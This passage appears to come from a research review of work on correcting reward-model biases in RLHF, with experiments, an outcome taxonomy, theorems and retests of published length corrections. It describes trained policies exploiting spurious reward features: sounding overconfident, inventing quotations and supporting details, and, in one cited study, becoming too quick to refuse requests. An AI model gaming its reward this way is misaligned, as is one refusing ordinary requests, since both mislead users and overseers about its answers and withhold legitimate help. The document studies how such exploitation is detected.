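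The evidence that this happened in the GRPO runs is incomplete. Mean stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 with the larger one, but 15 points of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A policy that only learned to sound more certain would still give the same answers, so a shift toward confidence alone does not explain the drop in accuracy.

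The policy may have exploited a feature that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who tested 17 features that the model might favor. The model rewarded 10 that a stronger judge disliked, including made-up quotations and invented supporting details. A policy that learned to invent details might well get more facts wrong, but the audit did not train a policy or test for confidence.

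Miao and colleagues earlier tested a similar length penalty with PPO on three other models. The win rate still fell late in training, and they found that the policies had become too quick to refuse requests. This supports the idea that a length penalty can leave other exploits open. But they did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalized policy, and excessive refusal is almost the opposite of overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals, and they used a single reward model, starting policy and set of training prompts, so the shift toward confidence may not occur with others.

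Several further experiments could help distinguish the two explanations:

- Researchers could ask the unpenalized policy for answers of about 170 tokens, without retraining it. If its accuracy fell as far as the penalized policy's, brevity itself would be the likely cause.
- They could repeat the penalized runs with a reward model corrected for its preference for confidence. Leng and colleagues offer two such corrections for PPO, which reduced calibration error while keeping performance close to that of standard PPO. If accuracy recovered while answers stayed short, the preference for confidence was to blame.
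- They could check whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers to the same prompt when length is equal. Lamparth and colleagues expect that it does, but they have not run this check on their policies.

Lamparth and colleagues also propose training with a range of smaller corrections. If one of them raises quality above the uncorrected level, the full correction was too strong. If none does, they conclude that the correction removed something informative. But in the worked example, no partial correction improves quality either, whether runs are compared at the same β or the same KL divergence. By this test, length would appear informative, which is true only in the sense that longer answers in that sample tend to contain more. The result would not show that adding length improves an answer.

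### Classifying the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They look at the change in true reward and at whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about quality once the other listed features are known.

| True reward after the correction | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
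|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| The same | Silent non-op: no visible effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In a contaminated success, the correction improves the answers overall but also changes another bias, which a researcher who looks only at quality will miss. The final label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the result depends on which answers researchers used to calculate the correction. For example, a length correction based on human preferences might succeed while one based on an LLM judge's preferences fails.

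Lamparth and colleagues class the runs with the larger penalty as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as spurious. A run gets this label if confidence changed and accuracy fell, whether or not one caused the other. If they had not measured confidence, the same runs would have counted as overcorrection.

### The two theorems

Researchers usually evaluate a correction on a fixed set of answers. They might check that the correlation between score and length has disappeared and that the reward model still picks the better answer in most pairs. According to the first theorem, no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the researchers know the true reward of every answer.

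The proof uses three features: length, a second spurious feature and quality. The reward model adds them with equal weight, and the correction removes length. In the fixed set of answers, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. Removing length changes the average of each of those two features by −ρ/β, where ρ is the feature's correlation with length. This is the same formula as in the earlier worked example.

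| Correlation of length with the second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

(The proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.1.) The four cases differ only in the starting policy. They have the same fixed answers, reward model, correction and true reward, so any score calculated from these is the same in all four.

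The word "substitution" is somewhat misleading because Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction. In the third case, the second spurious feature falls, so the policy exploits it less than before. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the feature would rise and the theorem would still hold.

The second theorem is that a researcher needs only the average true reward and the average of each listed feature under the two trained policies to identify the outcome. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes.

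The first theorem shows only that scores on fixed answers can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying accuracy. The models' accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed set of answer pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of PPO. The proof also depends on the fixed answers coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy and β is known, researchers can weight each answer by exp(score/β) to estimate the trained policies' averages without training. These estimates become unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

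Lamparth and colleagues also prove that accuracy and win rates on fixed answers don't reflect changes in the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β.

### Support for the optimization test, and its limits

The theorems support one part of the case for the optimization test. The effect of a reward depends on the starting policy, so researchers have to measure the answers that training or selection produces. But the first theorem doesn't rule out detecting bias with static probes. In all four cases, a regression on the fixed answers would recover the reward model's weights exactly and show that it rewards two features that add nothing to quality. Researchers can't tell from the fixed answers, however, how removing one of those rewards would change the trained policy.

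The theorems also concern corrections to a reward, whereas the optimization test usually compares a policy before and after training against an uncorrected judge. The second theorem also assumes that researchers know the true reward, but in practice they have only a gold measure, which may share the remaining bias. In the worked example with confidence, a gold measure equal to q + 0.1T would rise by about 0.17 both before and after the correction, at equal KL divergence, and so would hide the loss of quality.

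The method needs a stated list of spurious features and can detect changes only in those. If the list contains length, confidence and sycophancy, a correction can pass while the policy learns to invent quotations. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and advise researchers to claim only that they found no substitution among the features they measured. They also recommend repeating the evaluation with at least two starting policies from different model families.

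### Published length corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), assumes that a score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. It fits a smooth curve to score against length across all prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. The second, from *One Bias After Another*, compares long and short answers to the same prompt to find a direction in the reward model's internal representation that tracks length, then removes that direction.

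A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, with and without the corrections. The table gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers selected with each correction to those selected without it, so 50% means no change.

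| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
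| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Across all prompts together, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and there the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The two results can differ if, for example, open-ended prompts get longer answers and higher scores than simple ones. The curve then treats a score difference between prompts as an effect of length. Subtracting the curve penalizes the longer answers to any one prompt.

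On GSM8K, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favoring longer solutions to the same problem. This could happen if harder problems lead to longer solutions with lower scores. With the Llama-3.1-8B RB2 reward model, the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Removing the direction worked better, with higher win rates for four of the five reward models, but it lowered the win rate for the fifth. Most of the changes in win rate were small. Lamparth and colleagues used the same untuned calibration setting for every reward model, as the original work did, so a tuned calibration might do better.

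They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five this appeared only in the retest. Another twelve reported higher quality from trained policies or selected answers, but did not report how a stated list of other spurious features had changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure this kind of change in quality. Some of these corrections may well have succeeded despite the missing measurements. The retest measured length and quality but no other surface feature, so its failures could be either substitution or overcorrection.
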